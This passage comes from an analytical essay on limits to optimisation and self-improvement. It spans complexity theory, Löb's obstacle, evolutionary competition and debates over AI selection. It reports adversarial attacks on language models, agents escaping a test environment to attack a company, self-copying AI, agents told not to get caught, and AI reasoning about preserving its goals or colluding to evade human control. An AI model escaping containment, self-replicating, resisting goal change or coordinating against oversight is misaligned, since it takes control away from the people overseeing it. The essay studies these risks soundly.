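By this formula, attacks succeed about 34 per cent of the time against a model with 100 million parameters and 21 per cent against one with a billion. Each further reduction of 13 points needs a model ten times as large. The attacks in this average, such as random noise, masks and distorted pictures, were also fixed in advance. The Go results suggest that an attacker who adapts to the model would succeed more often.

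Results for language models are less encouraging. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared text-grading models with about one, three and eight billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and sentences inserted into the text misled the largest model most often. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) supports earlier findings that larger language models are not consistently more robust, while attackers who use more computing power do reliably better.

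Letting a model compute for longer before it answers seems to improve its resistance to attack more than making it larger does. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that longer computation helped against many kinds of attack, though not all, without training against those attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that the extra computation can help a great deal if training has prepared the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. It also warns that training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at ordinary tasks. If so, some remaining weakness may reflect a trade-off, as it does in hosts that keep odd-looking eggs.

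OpenAI has come closest to the deliberate search for weaknesses that Omohundro had in mind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models against each other. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods, and OpenAI used its attacks to train later products. The company reported that GPT-5.6, trained this way, resisted attacks better than any of its earlier models, but Wallace and colleagues still write that "robustness remains far from solved". In the Go experiments, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against after nine rounds, but a newly trained one still beat it, so a good record against familiar attackers is not enough to show that a system is robust.

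KataGo does not change between games, so anyone who finds a winning trick can repeat it, much as the bumper could provoke the same bird every day. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning. A self-modifying agent that changed after each defeat might lose a few games instead of thousands. But self-modification can also introduce new faults. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that self-modifying coding agents can acquire weaknesses from the benchmarks that select them.

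## What can no optimiser remove?

A self-modifying agent may leave some of its faults unfixed because finding them takes too much computing power, but other shortcomings would remain however much it used. Some proven limits apply only to search without foresight, so a designer can escape them. Others, such as Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase information, apply to natural selection, engineers and self-improving machines alike.

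### A single peak that takes too long to climb

Since Wright, biologists have mostly assumed that a population in a constant environment soon reaches the top of some fitness peak, even if a low one. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, however, Kaznatcheev (2013) showed that on some landscapes the climb takes so long that a population would never finish it in practice, although nothing blocks the way.

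A small landscape shows how a climb can become so long. Suppose that there are three genes, each with two versions, 0 and 1, and that the eight genotypes rank as follows, from least to most fit:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each genotype is one mutation away from the next, so the only peak is 100. A population at 000 could reach it with one mutation in the first gene. But if it always took the smallest improvement available, it would pass through all eight genotypes in seven steps. With a fourth gene added in front, the population would follow the same route while the new gene is 0, switch that gene to 1, and then follow the route in reverse, taking 15 steps in total. With 60 genes, the climb would take about 10¹⁸ steps. Victor Klee and George Minty used this kind of doubling in a construction that *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*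 (2026) describes as the model for many later ones.

A population would have to be very unlucky to keep taking the smallest improvement, and one that took the largest would reach this peak in a single step. However, on some landscapes better rules are also slow. Kaznatcheev adapted a proof about populations that choose at random among the available improvements. His landscape has sign epistasis but only one peak, and every genotype has an uphill path to it with no more steps than there are genes. Even so, a population that starts at a random point will almost certainly take a superpolynomial number of steps to get there, one that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes.

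In 2019 Kaznatcheev described similar landscapes for populations that always take the best mutation available. According to *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019), biologists often model very large populations this way. Srivastava and colleagues repeat his example of a genotype with 120 loci (places where a mutation can occur), for which the climb would take longer than the age of the universe even if a new mutation took over the population every second. If the climb doubled in length with every two loci, it would take about 2⁶⁰ seconds, which is more than twice that age.

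A designer who understood how the genes interact could find the short path and make at most 120 changes. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs a landscape where the advantage of foresight is even clearer. Every uphill path from one starting genotype is exponentially long. But the genes form a chain of groups of eight, and each group interacts only with its neighbours, so a computer can find the best genotype by working along the chain. For each of the 256 possible settings of a group, it records the highest fitness that the groups so far can contribute. Moving on to the next group takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 comparisons, so a chain of 100 groups takes about 6.5 million. If the climb doubled in length with each group, a population would need about 10³⁰ steps for the same chain.

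This limit therefore applies only to a search in which every step must be an improvement. Natural selection can still improve organisms under this limit, because fitness rises with each step.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature, or how common they might be, and that the models greatly simplify evolution. The length of an uphill path depends heavily on how genes interact. Kaznatcheev and Volgering cite a proof that if genes interact only in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops, an uphill path through *d* genes has at most *d*(*d* + 1)/2 steps, which is 7,260 for 120 genes.

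Kaznatcheev pointed out that *E. coli* in a long-running laboratory experiment were still becoming fitter after 50,000 generations in constant conditions. A very long climb would be consistent with this, but there are other explanations. By one estimate he cites, as few as 100 beneficial mutations spread in the first 20,000 generations, so each one may have been slow to arise and spread. The bacteria may also have crossed small valleys from one peak to another.

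### Landscapes that are hard even for a designer

Other landscapes are hard to climb even for an optimiser that can see how all the genes interact. In the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed in the 1980s, an organism has *N* genes. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of *K* other genes, and the organism's fitness is the sum of these contributions. If *K* is 2, each contribution depends on three genes, which have eight combinations. A designer could write down the complete landscape for 1,000 genes as 8,000 numbers and a list of which genes interact.

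Kaznatcheev proved that when *K* is 2 or more, finding even a local peak is "PLS-complete". PLS stands for polynomial local search. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can quickly do three things:

- produce a design to start from;
- score any design;
- find a better neighbouring design, or confirm that there is none.

"Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With 100 genes, for example, 100³ is a million, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰.

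Dividing a school class into two groups to separate pupils who quarrel is an everyday problem in PLS. Suppose the teacher scores each quarrelling pair by how badly they get on. The teacher can start with any division, add up the scores of the separated pairs, and check whether moving one pupil to the other group would raise the total. A local peak is a division that no single move improves.

The PLS-complete problems are the hardest in PLS, because a fast method for any one of them could be used to solve every problem in the class quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no optimiser can quickly find a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2. This limit would apply to selection with sex and genetic drift, and to an engineer who studied the whole description of the landscape and changed many genes at once. When *K*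 is 0 or 1, a computer can quickly find even the highest peak.

PLS-completeness means that an optimiser can't be sure of reaching a peak, where no improvement remains, but it can still make progress. By the definition of PLS, an optimiser that has not reached a peak can always find another improvement quickly. It may still get close to a peak. Orlin, Punnen and Schulz showed in 2004 that for a large family of problems in PLS, a computer can quickly find a design that no neighbour beats by more than 1 per cent, or any other small margin chosen in advance. PLS-completeness also concerns the worst landscapes, and many others with the same *K* may be easy.

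An optimiser cannot always avoid hard problems by using simple rules. Some psychologists think that people make good decisions without much calculation because evolution has given them quick rules that suit their environment. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that evolution would then face the hard problem instead of the mind, because no process can reliably find the right set of rules in polynomial time. A designer choosing rules for a robot would have the same difficulty. Evolution or a designer might still find a good set in many cases.

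### Is there a best way to search?

No search method does better than all others when every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert and William Macready published proofs of this in 1997. Their results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

Suppose each of three designs, A, B and C, either works or fails, which makes eight possible combinations. One engineer tests A and then B, while another tests A and then C. Each finds a working design in six of the eight combinations, and no other choice of two designs would do better.

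But suppose that A and B are so similar that they either both work or both fail. Only four combinations are then possible. An engineer who tests A and B finds a working design in two of them, while an engineer who tests A and C succeeds in three. Someone who knows how the designs are related can therefore choose the better method.

Most real problems have some structure of this kind. Making a wing a millimetre longer usually changes its lift only slightly, so tests of one wing are informative about similar wings. The theorems average over every conceivable problem, and most of those have no pattern, so we could learn nothing about similar wings by testing one. The theorems therefore rule out a search method that is best for every problem, but an optimiser can still become better at the problems it meets, as long as they have the patterns it has learned.

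### Programs that check and improve other programs

Before making a change, a self-improving system might try to check that the new program will never do something harmful. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, implies that no program can make this check for every other program. The theorem covers any property of programs' behaviour, rather than their code, that some programs have and others lack.

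Suppose a company sells a checker that is supposed to determine whether any program will ever print the word "error". A customer writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program stops without printing anything if the checker outputs yes, and prints "error" if it outputs no, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

A system can still verify particular changes. In 2009, for instance, researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. A cautious system could reject every change it couldn't verify, but it would miss some that were safe and useful. Because of Rice's theorem, no checker can remove this inefficiency entirely, although better checkers can reduce it.

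A system might also search for the fastest possible program for each task. Some tasks do have a best method, such as sorting five items by comparing two at a time. The items can be in any of 120 orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders. Every method must therefore sometimes use at least seven comparisons, and one method never uses more.

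In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some other tasks have no fastest program. However fast a program is, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Suppose one program takes 2*ⁿ* steps for an input of *n* letters. A second might take 2 to the power of *n*/2 steps, a third 2 to the power of *n*/4, and so on. For an input of 100 letters, these three would take about 10³⁰, 10¹⁵ and 30 million steps. The number of steps never falls to zero, because each new program may be faster than the one before only on longer inputs.

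Blum's speed-up theorem thus shows that these tasks have no fastest program, since any program for them can be improved on. It provides no general method for finding the faster program. Blum constructed the tasks for his proof, and the theorem does not imply that everyday tasks also lack a fastest program.

### Must a machine prove that a change will help?

In 2003 Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that could rewrite any part of itself. While one part of the program works on its current task, another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and goal, along with known facts about its surroundings. The machine makes a change only after proving that doing so now will serve its goal better than continuing to search.

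Suppose the machine often adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one at a time. It could prove that *n*(*n* + 1)/2 always gives the same answer, and that using this formula would save enough time to justify the change. Schmidhuber argued that such a machine would not get stuck at a local optimum, because before each change it must compare making that change with waiting for a better one. His argument holds only if the machine's axioms are correct.

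Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to ignore any improvement whose value it couldn't prove. In practice this would exclude most of the changes that engineers make, because nobody can prove, for example, that a new way of choosing experiments will lead to more discoveries. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving their value.

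A machine that requires proof before acting also has trouble verifying that a successor is safe, as Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose that a machine acts only after proving from its axioms that the action is safe. Before building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, it must prove that any action the successor proves safe really will be safe.

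A self-improving machine cannot in general prove that its successor's proofs of safety can be trusted. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements that the system can already prove. The machine would therefore have to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions was safe, which would leave little point in building a successor that could think faster.

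The machine can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only a machine with even weaker ones. If there were ten levels of axioms, the line of approved successors would end when the levels ran out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described ways to avoid this decline, but each had drawbacks. Trusting a successor too easily also causes trouble. Suppose a machine's goal is for someone to press a button at least once, at any time. It might leave this to its successor, which could leave it to the next one for the same reason, so nobody ever presses the button.

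Garrabrant and colleagues made more progress in 2016 with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. They proved that in the long run the method comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. However, it needs an impractical amount of computing power, and there is no useful bound on how long this takes.

Löb's theorem prevents a machine from being certain that an equally powerful reasoner is right, but not from improving. A machine can still prove that a new multiplication routine gives the same answers as the old one, since this does not require proving that all its reasoning is sound. A machine that accepts strong evidence instead of proof can go further, at some risk of error.

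### When can a learner do without its teacher?

A self-improving system may also need to determine when it has learned enough. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers a program that learns a rule by asking a teacher questions and can rewrite the part of itself that chooses the questions. Lu asks when the program can stop consulting the teacher and be guaranteed to answer every future question correctly.

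In Lu's model, every input has a known list of yes-or-no features. The hidden rule selects some of these features and gives the answer 1 if an odd number of them are present, and 0 otherwise. Write each input's features as a row of 1s and 0s, and add two rows by adding each column and replacing any 2 with 0. Lu's main theorem then has these parts:

- The learner can be certain about every input if and only if it can produce every possible row by adding together rows it has asked about.
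- If *r* well-chosen rows are enough to produce all the others, the learner needs at most *r* questions, and no method can guarantee to need fewer.
- The learner can keep rewriting how it chooses questions, provided that a protected part of the program rejects any question that would add nothing new.
- The finished rule works without the teacher, but it does not let the program compute anything that was impossible with its original resources.

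Lu illustrates this with whole numbers in binary. The features are whether a number has a 1 in its units, twos and fours places, and the hidden rule uses the units and twos. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that used only the fours place would give the same three answers but be wrong about 1. The question about 6 added no information, because its row is the sum of the rows for 3 and 5. If the learner had asked about 1 instead, the three questions would have settled the answer for every whole number.

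The learner can be certain only because someone has specified which rows are possible. Lu proved that no general procedure can determine which rows are possible from arbitrary program code, even with only one feature. A similar difficulty arises when the learner has two candidate programs and needs a list of test questions that will reveal any difference between them, because a search for a disagreement never ends if the programs always agree.

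Lu also shows that a program cannot revise itself to compute anything beyond what its original resources make computable, even if it rewrites the part that makes the revisions. An ordinary program therefore could not rewrite itself into one that decides, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

These results assume that the teacher never makes a mistake, that the rule never changes and that the learner knows in advance which family the rule belongs to. They also place no limit on time or memory, so a program that takes a second counts as no more capable than one that takes a billion years. Lu therefore says that the theory does not limit practical improvement.

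Simulations in the same paper show that being certain is much harder than being right almost all the time. In one set of trials, 99 per cent of inputs came from a limited range of patterns. Learners that aimed for an error rate of at most 2 per cent could dismiss the teacher in 91 per cent of trials. Learners that waited for inputs to arrive and insisted on certainty could do so in only 5 per cent. Those that knew which questions to ask always succeeded.

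### Would an AI want to improve itself?

An AI able to improve itself might also choose not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argued that a more capable successor might have different goals and destroy the original or take its resources. Many people fear superhuman AI for the same reasons. Salib was challenging the common view that an AI would have a reason to improve itself because greater capability helps achieve almost any goal.

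His main example is an AI trained to make paper clips. It received rewards for bending metal into the right shape, and so came to value bending metal rather than making paper clips. If it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting metal is more efficient, and come to value casting instead. The successor would then make more paper clips, but the original AI would regard it as a failure.

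Salib thinks that other kinds of self-improvement are risky too. If an AI wants to bend metal itself, a copy with the same goal would be a competitor. Faster hardware is safer, but he suggests that thinking much faster might still change what an AI values. He also argues, in a comment on the Alignment Forum (as petersalib), that an AI that modifies its own code runs the same risk as one that builds a separate successor.

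Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can ensure that their goals survive the change. If so, progress would pause at roughly human level, unless people pushed it further. An arms race might force AI systems to improve themselves anyway, but he thinks they could avoid one, either by showing each other their code or because there would be few of them.

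The best reply is that many improvements don't put an AI's goals at much risk. An AI could use a faster routine that it had proved equivalent to the old one, build better tools or collect more data. Changes to its scaffold could also add up to a large improvement without any retraining.

An AI might also accept some risk for a large enough gain. Suppose that, by its own measure, it would achieve 10 units of value if it stayed as it was. A successor would achieve 100 if it kept the AI's goals and nothing if it did not. The AI should build the successor if the chance that it keeps those goals is above 10 per cent. It should accept a lower chance if it expects people to replace it soon anyway. Salib recognises that people may continue to build more capable systems whatever existing systems prefer.

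Recognising the danger does not seem to be enough to make today's systems refuse. Salib reported that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. Newer language models nevertheless help to build their successors, as Claude does at Anthropic. These models may have no lasting goals that they would try to protect, in which case Salib's argument does not apply to them. The argument would give an AI with such goals a reason to avoid particular changes until it could check their effects, but not to avoid all improvement.

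## Does competition bring the waste back?

The limits described so far apply to an optimiser working alone. Organisms also have rivals, and rivals can waste a great deal even when each has found the best design for its situation, so better search would not remove this kind of waste.

### A contest with ten rivals

Suppose that ten rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Nobody gets their spending back, not even the winner. If the other nine spend 9 each, or 81 together, a rival that spends *x* gains on average:

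100 × *x*/(*x* + 81) − *x*

This is highest when *x* is 9. The rival then wins a tenth of the time and gains 10 − 9 = 1 on average. Spending 8 or 10 would bring slightly less. When everyone spends 9, nobody can do better by changing alone, and the ten together use up 90 to win 100.

They would all be better off spending 1 each, because each would still have one chance in ten and would gain 9 on average. But any one of them could then raise its spending to 21, win 70 per cent of the time and gain 49 on average, so the low spending would not last.

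In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price gave biologists a name for outcomes that do last. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can outreproduce once nearly everyone follows it. Strategy S is stable against an alternative T if either of these holds:

- S does better than T against opponents that play S;
- S and T do equally well against opponents that play S, but S does better than T against opponents that play T.

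In a large population whose members meet at random in groups of ten, spending 9 meets the first condition. A strategy can be stable under this definition without being efficient.

### Trees and tails

A forest tree needs to be tall mainly because its neighbours are. About the same amount of sunlight falls on a hectare whether the treetops are at 5 metres or 50, so the trees would save a great deal of wood if they all stopped at 5. Dawkins imagined a "Forest of Friendship" whose trees agree to stay short. In a real forest, a tree that grew to 6 metres would shade its 5-metre neighbours and leave more offspring. Some of the height would be useful anyway, because it helps a tree spread its seeds and keeps its leaves away from fires and grazing animals.

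Farmers have removed some of this waste from their fields. In the 1960s, breeders introduced short-stemmed wheat and rice, which put less of their growth into straw and more into grain. Peter Jennings and Jose de Jesus reported in 1968 that the rice varieties with the highest yields when grown alone were poor competitors and soon dwindled when mixed with tall, leafy ones. The short plants survive in a farmer's field because the farmer controls which plants grow around them.

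Competition for mates can be wasteful too. R. A. Fisher suggested how a peacock's long tail could evolve even if it were useless. If some females prefer long tails, their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference. The sons attract females that share their mother's taste, so the tail and the preference spread together. This runaway process stops only when the damage to the males' survival balances their extra matings. At that point, a female that chose a short-tailed mate would have sons that lived longer but attracted fewer females.

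Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that the tail is instead an honest signal of a male's condition. Suppose that a mating adds 10 to a male's fitness, and that each unit of tail subtracts 1 if he is healthy and 2 if he is sickly. If females accept only males with six units, a healthy male gains 4 by growing the tail, while a sickly one would lose 2. Females can then rely on the tail when choosing a mate. But if they could inspect a male's health directly, healthy males could mate without growing the tail and avoid losing 6.

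The evidence on peacocks is mixed. Marion Petrie reported in 1994 that the chicks of males with more elaborate trains grew and survived better, which supports the idea that the train is an honest signal. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues watched peafowl in Japan for seven years and reported in 2008 that females showed no preference for elaborate trains. The train may also be less of a burden than it looks, since Graham Askew found in 2014 that removing it made no significant difference to how well the birds took off.

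### Genes and cells that cheat

Conflict can also occur within one body. A parent normally passes on each of its two copies of a gene with equal probability, but some genes raise their own chances of being passed on. The t-haplotype is a variant of a large part of one mouse chromosome. It makes several products that impair swimming in all of a male's sperm, and another that protects the sperm carrying it. A male with one copy passes it to 90 per cent or more of his young. Many versions kill any embryo that inherits two copies.

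In a simple model, carrier males pass on the t-haplotype 90 per cent of the time, carrier females pass it on half the time, and two copies are always fatal. While the t-haplotype is rare, the share of mice carrying it grows by 40 per cent each generation. It stops spreading when two-thirds of adults carry it, at which point a fifth of embryos inherit two copies and die. Wild populations usually have far fewer carriers, partly because carrier males' damaged sperm do badly when a female mates with several males.

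To get rid of the t-haplotype, a designer would need to remove every copy. In the model, if 1 per cent of adults still carried it, about half would carry it again 16 generations later.

Cheats can even destroy the population they live in, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is vulnerable to this because its cells need one another to survive starvation. When food runs out, around 100,000 cells gather into a mound, where some turn into hardy spores and many die. Some mutants cheat, making few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

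Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed several of these cheating strains with normal bacteria and took the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. In some mixtures the cheats remained common and did little damage, while in others they survived only after the population had crashed. In the rest, either the cheats died out and the normal bacteria recovered, or the whole population died. Cheats could outcompete the normal bacteria within a mixture and still leave too few normal cells to make spores. In nature, groups without cheats can replace the groups that cheats have ruined, so such extinctions may stay local.

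### Foresight and enforcement

Foresight alone does not remove this waste. In the contest for a prize of 100, if one rival foresaw the waste and cut its spending to 1 while the others continued to spend 9 each, its average gain would fall from 1 to about 0.2. If all ten had foresight, each could predict that the others would spend 9, and would therefore have the same reason to spend 9 itself. Rivals that expect to meet again can sometimes keep spending down by threatening to retaliate, but this is harder with ten rivals than with two.

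An agreement works if somebody can enforce it. When everyone has agreed to spend 1, a cheat can gain at most 49 − 9 = 40, so an average penalty above 40 removes the temptation. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to be above 80. The inspections are worthwhile if they use up less than the 80 that the agreement saves.

Natural selection has produced some enforcement itself. Worker honeybees can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers usually eat these eggs. In colonies with a queen, workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs but are the mothers of only about 0.1 per cent of adult males. This policing could evolve because it helps spread the genes of the workers that do it, but trees have no comparable way to punish a neighbour for growing tall.

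### Would people's successors escape?

People can write laws and treaties to limit competition, but they often fail to agree on them. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what unrestrained competition might do to humanity's descendants, including digital minds that could copy themselves. He feared that those who spent everything on work and reproduction would outcompete those who spent part of their resources on play, art or friendship. In the worst case, minds would hand over one function after another to unconscious specialist programs, until the economy was thriving but no conscious beings were left to enjoy it.

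A small difference in growth rates can produce a large difference in wealth if it lasts long enough. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One group's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, and the other's grows by 4.5 per cent because it spends a tenth of its returns on leisure. After 1,000 years, the first group is about 118 times as rich as the second.

Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It could tax or forbid the behaviour that would otherwise win, much as a farmer keeps tall plants out of a field of short ones. It would also need to prevent the same competition from starting again inside itself.

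In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the outcome that Bostrom feared an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a plausible example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. People could not have chosen a different outcome, because they had no way to coordinate across the world.

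Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- a world government;
- strong coordination among states without a world government;
- a technology that makes defence so much easier than attack that a group can safely ignore its rivals, as some remote islanders could before ships reached them.

If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of these three conditions, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three are missing. For example, if the chance of no world government is 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination without one is 60 per cent, and the chance of no defensive advantage without either is 50 per cent, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 18 per cent, provided that humanity survives. Assadi endorses no particular figure, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident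 about at least one of the conditions.

Many countries today keep customs and rules that seem to put them at a disadvantage, so competition may look weaker than this argument supposes. Assadi suggests two reasons this might not last. Most people now live far above subsistence, but they might not if economic growth ended and populations kept rising. Technology also changes too fast for selection to eliminate the institutions that suit it badly, just as a changing environment leaves animals with outdated traits.

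### Are AI systems already evolving?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition could shape AI systems much sooner. AI systems differ from one another, developers copy features from one generation to the next, and some designs spread more widely than others. These are the standard conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. Agents in the second group have more options, so their companies will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them.

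He predicts that the most successful systems will be "selfish", meaning they increase their own influence at people's expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without bad motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI that puts people out of work as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answered in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders seldom let a dog reproduce after it attacks people, so many breeds have become gentle. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and they consider AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. They also point out that airlines became safer while competing, because a crash can bring lawsuits, new regulations and a loss of passengers.

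Eric Drexler similarly argues, in a passage that Boudry quotes in *What Does AI Want?*, that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". A single product may also consist of dozens of models that each run briefly for one task, which leaves no lasting individual to compete for survival.

Boudry and Friederich do not think domestication guarantees safety, since people have bred fighting dogs and could breed AI weapons. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power.

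Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, think that this is getting closer. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. Anyone can download and alter an open model, so many people with different aims influence which versions spread. They also think that selecting AI systems for intelligence might make them harder to control, unlike breeding cows for more milk.

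Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a thousand breeders are still breeders, and that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The first point is fair, although breeders could still breed an AI for fraud. The chess example is weaker evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while newer agents can run code and use the internet.

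Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. A reader of Boudry's later essay pointed to the recent attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a closed test environment. The attack shows that containment can fail, but to evolve, the agents would also have needed to leave copies that differed from one another and competed.

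There is more agreement about what to do. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, though he expects any that escape to cause a long contest with defenders, as computer viruses have, rather than a catastrophe. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable tests of when a system can evolve, because regulators cannot otherwise tell a breeder scenario from an ecosystem.

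The domestication argument is a good reply to the claim that market competition must make AI systems selfish, but it does not address competition between the breeders, which in this case are companies. Ten companies with perfectly obedient AI systems would still spend 90 in total to win a prize of 100, and each might accept risks that all ten would prefer to avoid.

### An economy that produces only machines

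*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if machines controlled their own reproduction. In its economy, firms use machines and electricity to make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software fixes *h*, the number of copies the machine makes of itself before it makes anything for people. An efficient machine has an *h* of 1, so it just replaces itself.

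Suppose a machine can make three units of output in each period. An efficient machine makes one copy of itself and two units of consumer goods. A rogue machine with an *h* of 1.1 makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they supply both with equal electricity, and the rogue's descendants increase by 10 per cent each period. Because the total electricity supply is fixed, each machine gets less as the machines multiply. Eventually, each makes only its own replacement, and people get no consumer goods.

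If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can prevent this. Rogue machines can sell for nothing, in which case a firm would lose money by supplying one with enough electricity to spread. The efficient economy can then be stable.

Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers' information about how many copies a machine makes is imperfect, however accurate it is, the only stable outcome is again one in which people consume nothing. A rogue's reproductive advantage is proportional to its excess copying, but the market's penalty shrinks much faster as the excess gets smaller. For example, if the excess is *d*, the advantage might be *d* and the penalty 100*d*². At an excess of 0.1, the penalty is ten times the advantage, so the rogue dies out. At 0.001, the penalty is only a tenth of the advantage, so the rogue spreads. Better information would raise the 100, but a rogue with a small enough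 excess would still spread.

The model assumes that people cannot change a machine's software and that every machine installs its own software in the machines it builds. Boudry and Friederich would say that this assumes domestication has already failed. The proof also does not show that the collapse would be quick. At the last example's net advantage of 0.0009 per period, a rogue's descendants would take nearly 8,000 periods to multiply a thousandfold, which might give people time to intervene. The result is best read as a warning against relying on market prices alone once machines control their own copying.

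### Could designed agents make better agreements?

Designed agents might be able to show one another how they will behave, which trees and peacocks cannot do. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. In the contest for a prize of 100, all ten players could submit this program: "If the other nine programs are identical to this one, spend 1. Otherwise spend 9." Each would then gain 9 on average. A player that submitted anything else would face nine rivals spending 9 each, and could gain at most 1 on average.

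This agreement is fragile, because even a harmless difference in the code would end it. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a sturdier method for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem makes it hard for a self-improving machine to trust its successor, but here it implies that two such programs will find the proofs and cooperate even if their code differs.

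Assadi discusses several other ways to make promises binding. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty. In the contest, a deposit of more than 80 would be enough if inspectors caught half of all cheats. Cryptography might let a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing others. Rivals might also build robots together to enforce their agreements.

All of this depends on the parties being able to trust what they inspect. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote deceptive software that looked honest, for use in a fictional nuclear inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Modern AI systems are harder to inspect, because much of their behaviour depends on parameters that people cannot read and that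 an AI might not understand much better. An agent also has to show that the program it reveals is the one it will run.

Agreement among AI agents could also harm everyone else. Companies that agree not to compete on price avoid a contest with each other, but their customers pay more. AI systems that could make binding promises to one another might use those promises to evade human control. A single world power could also end wasteful contests, but if it chose bad goals, no rival would be left to resist it.
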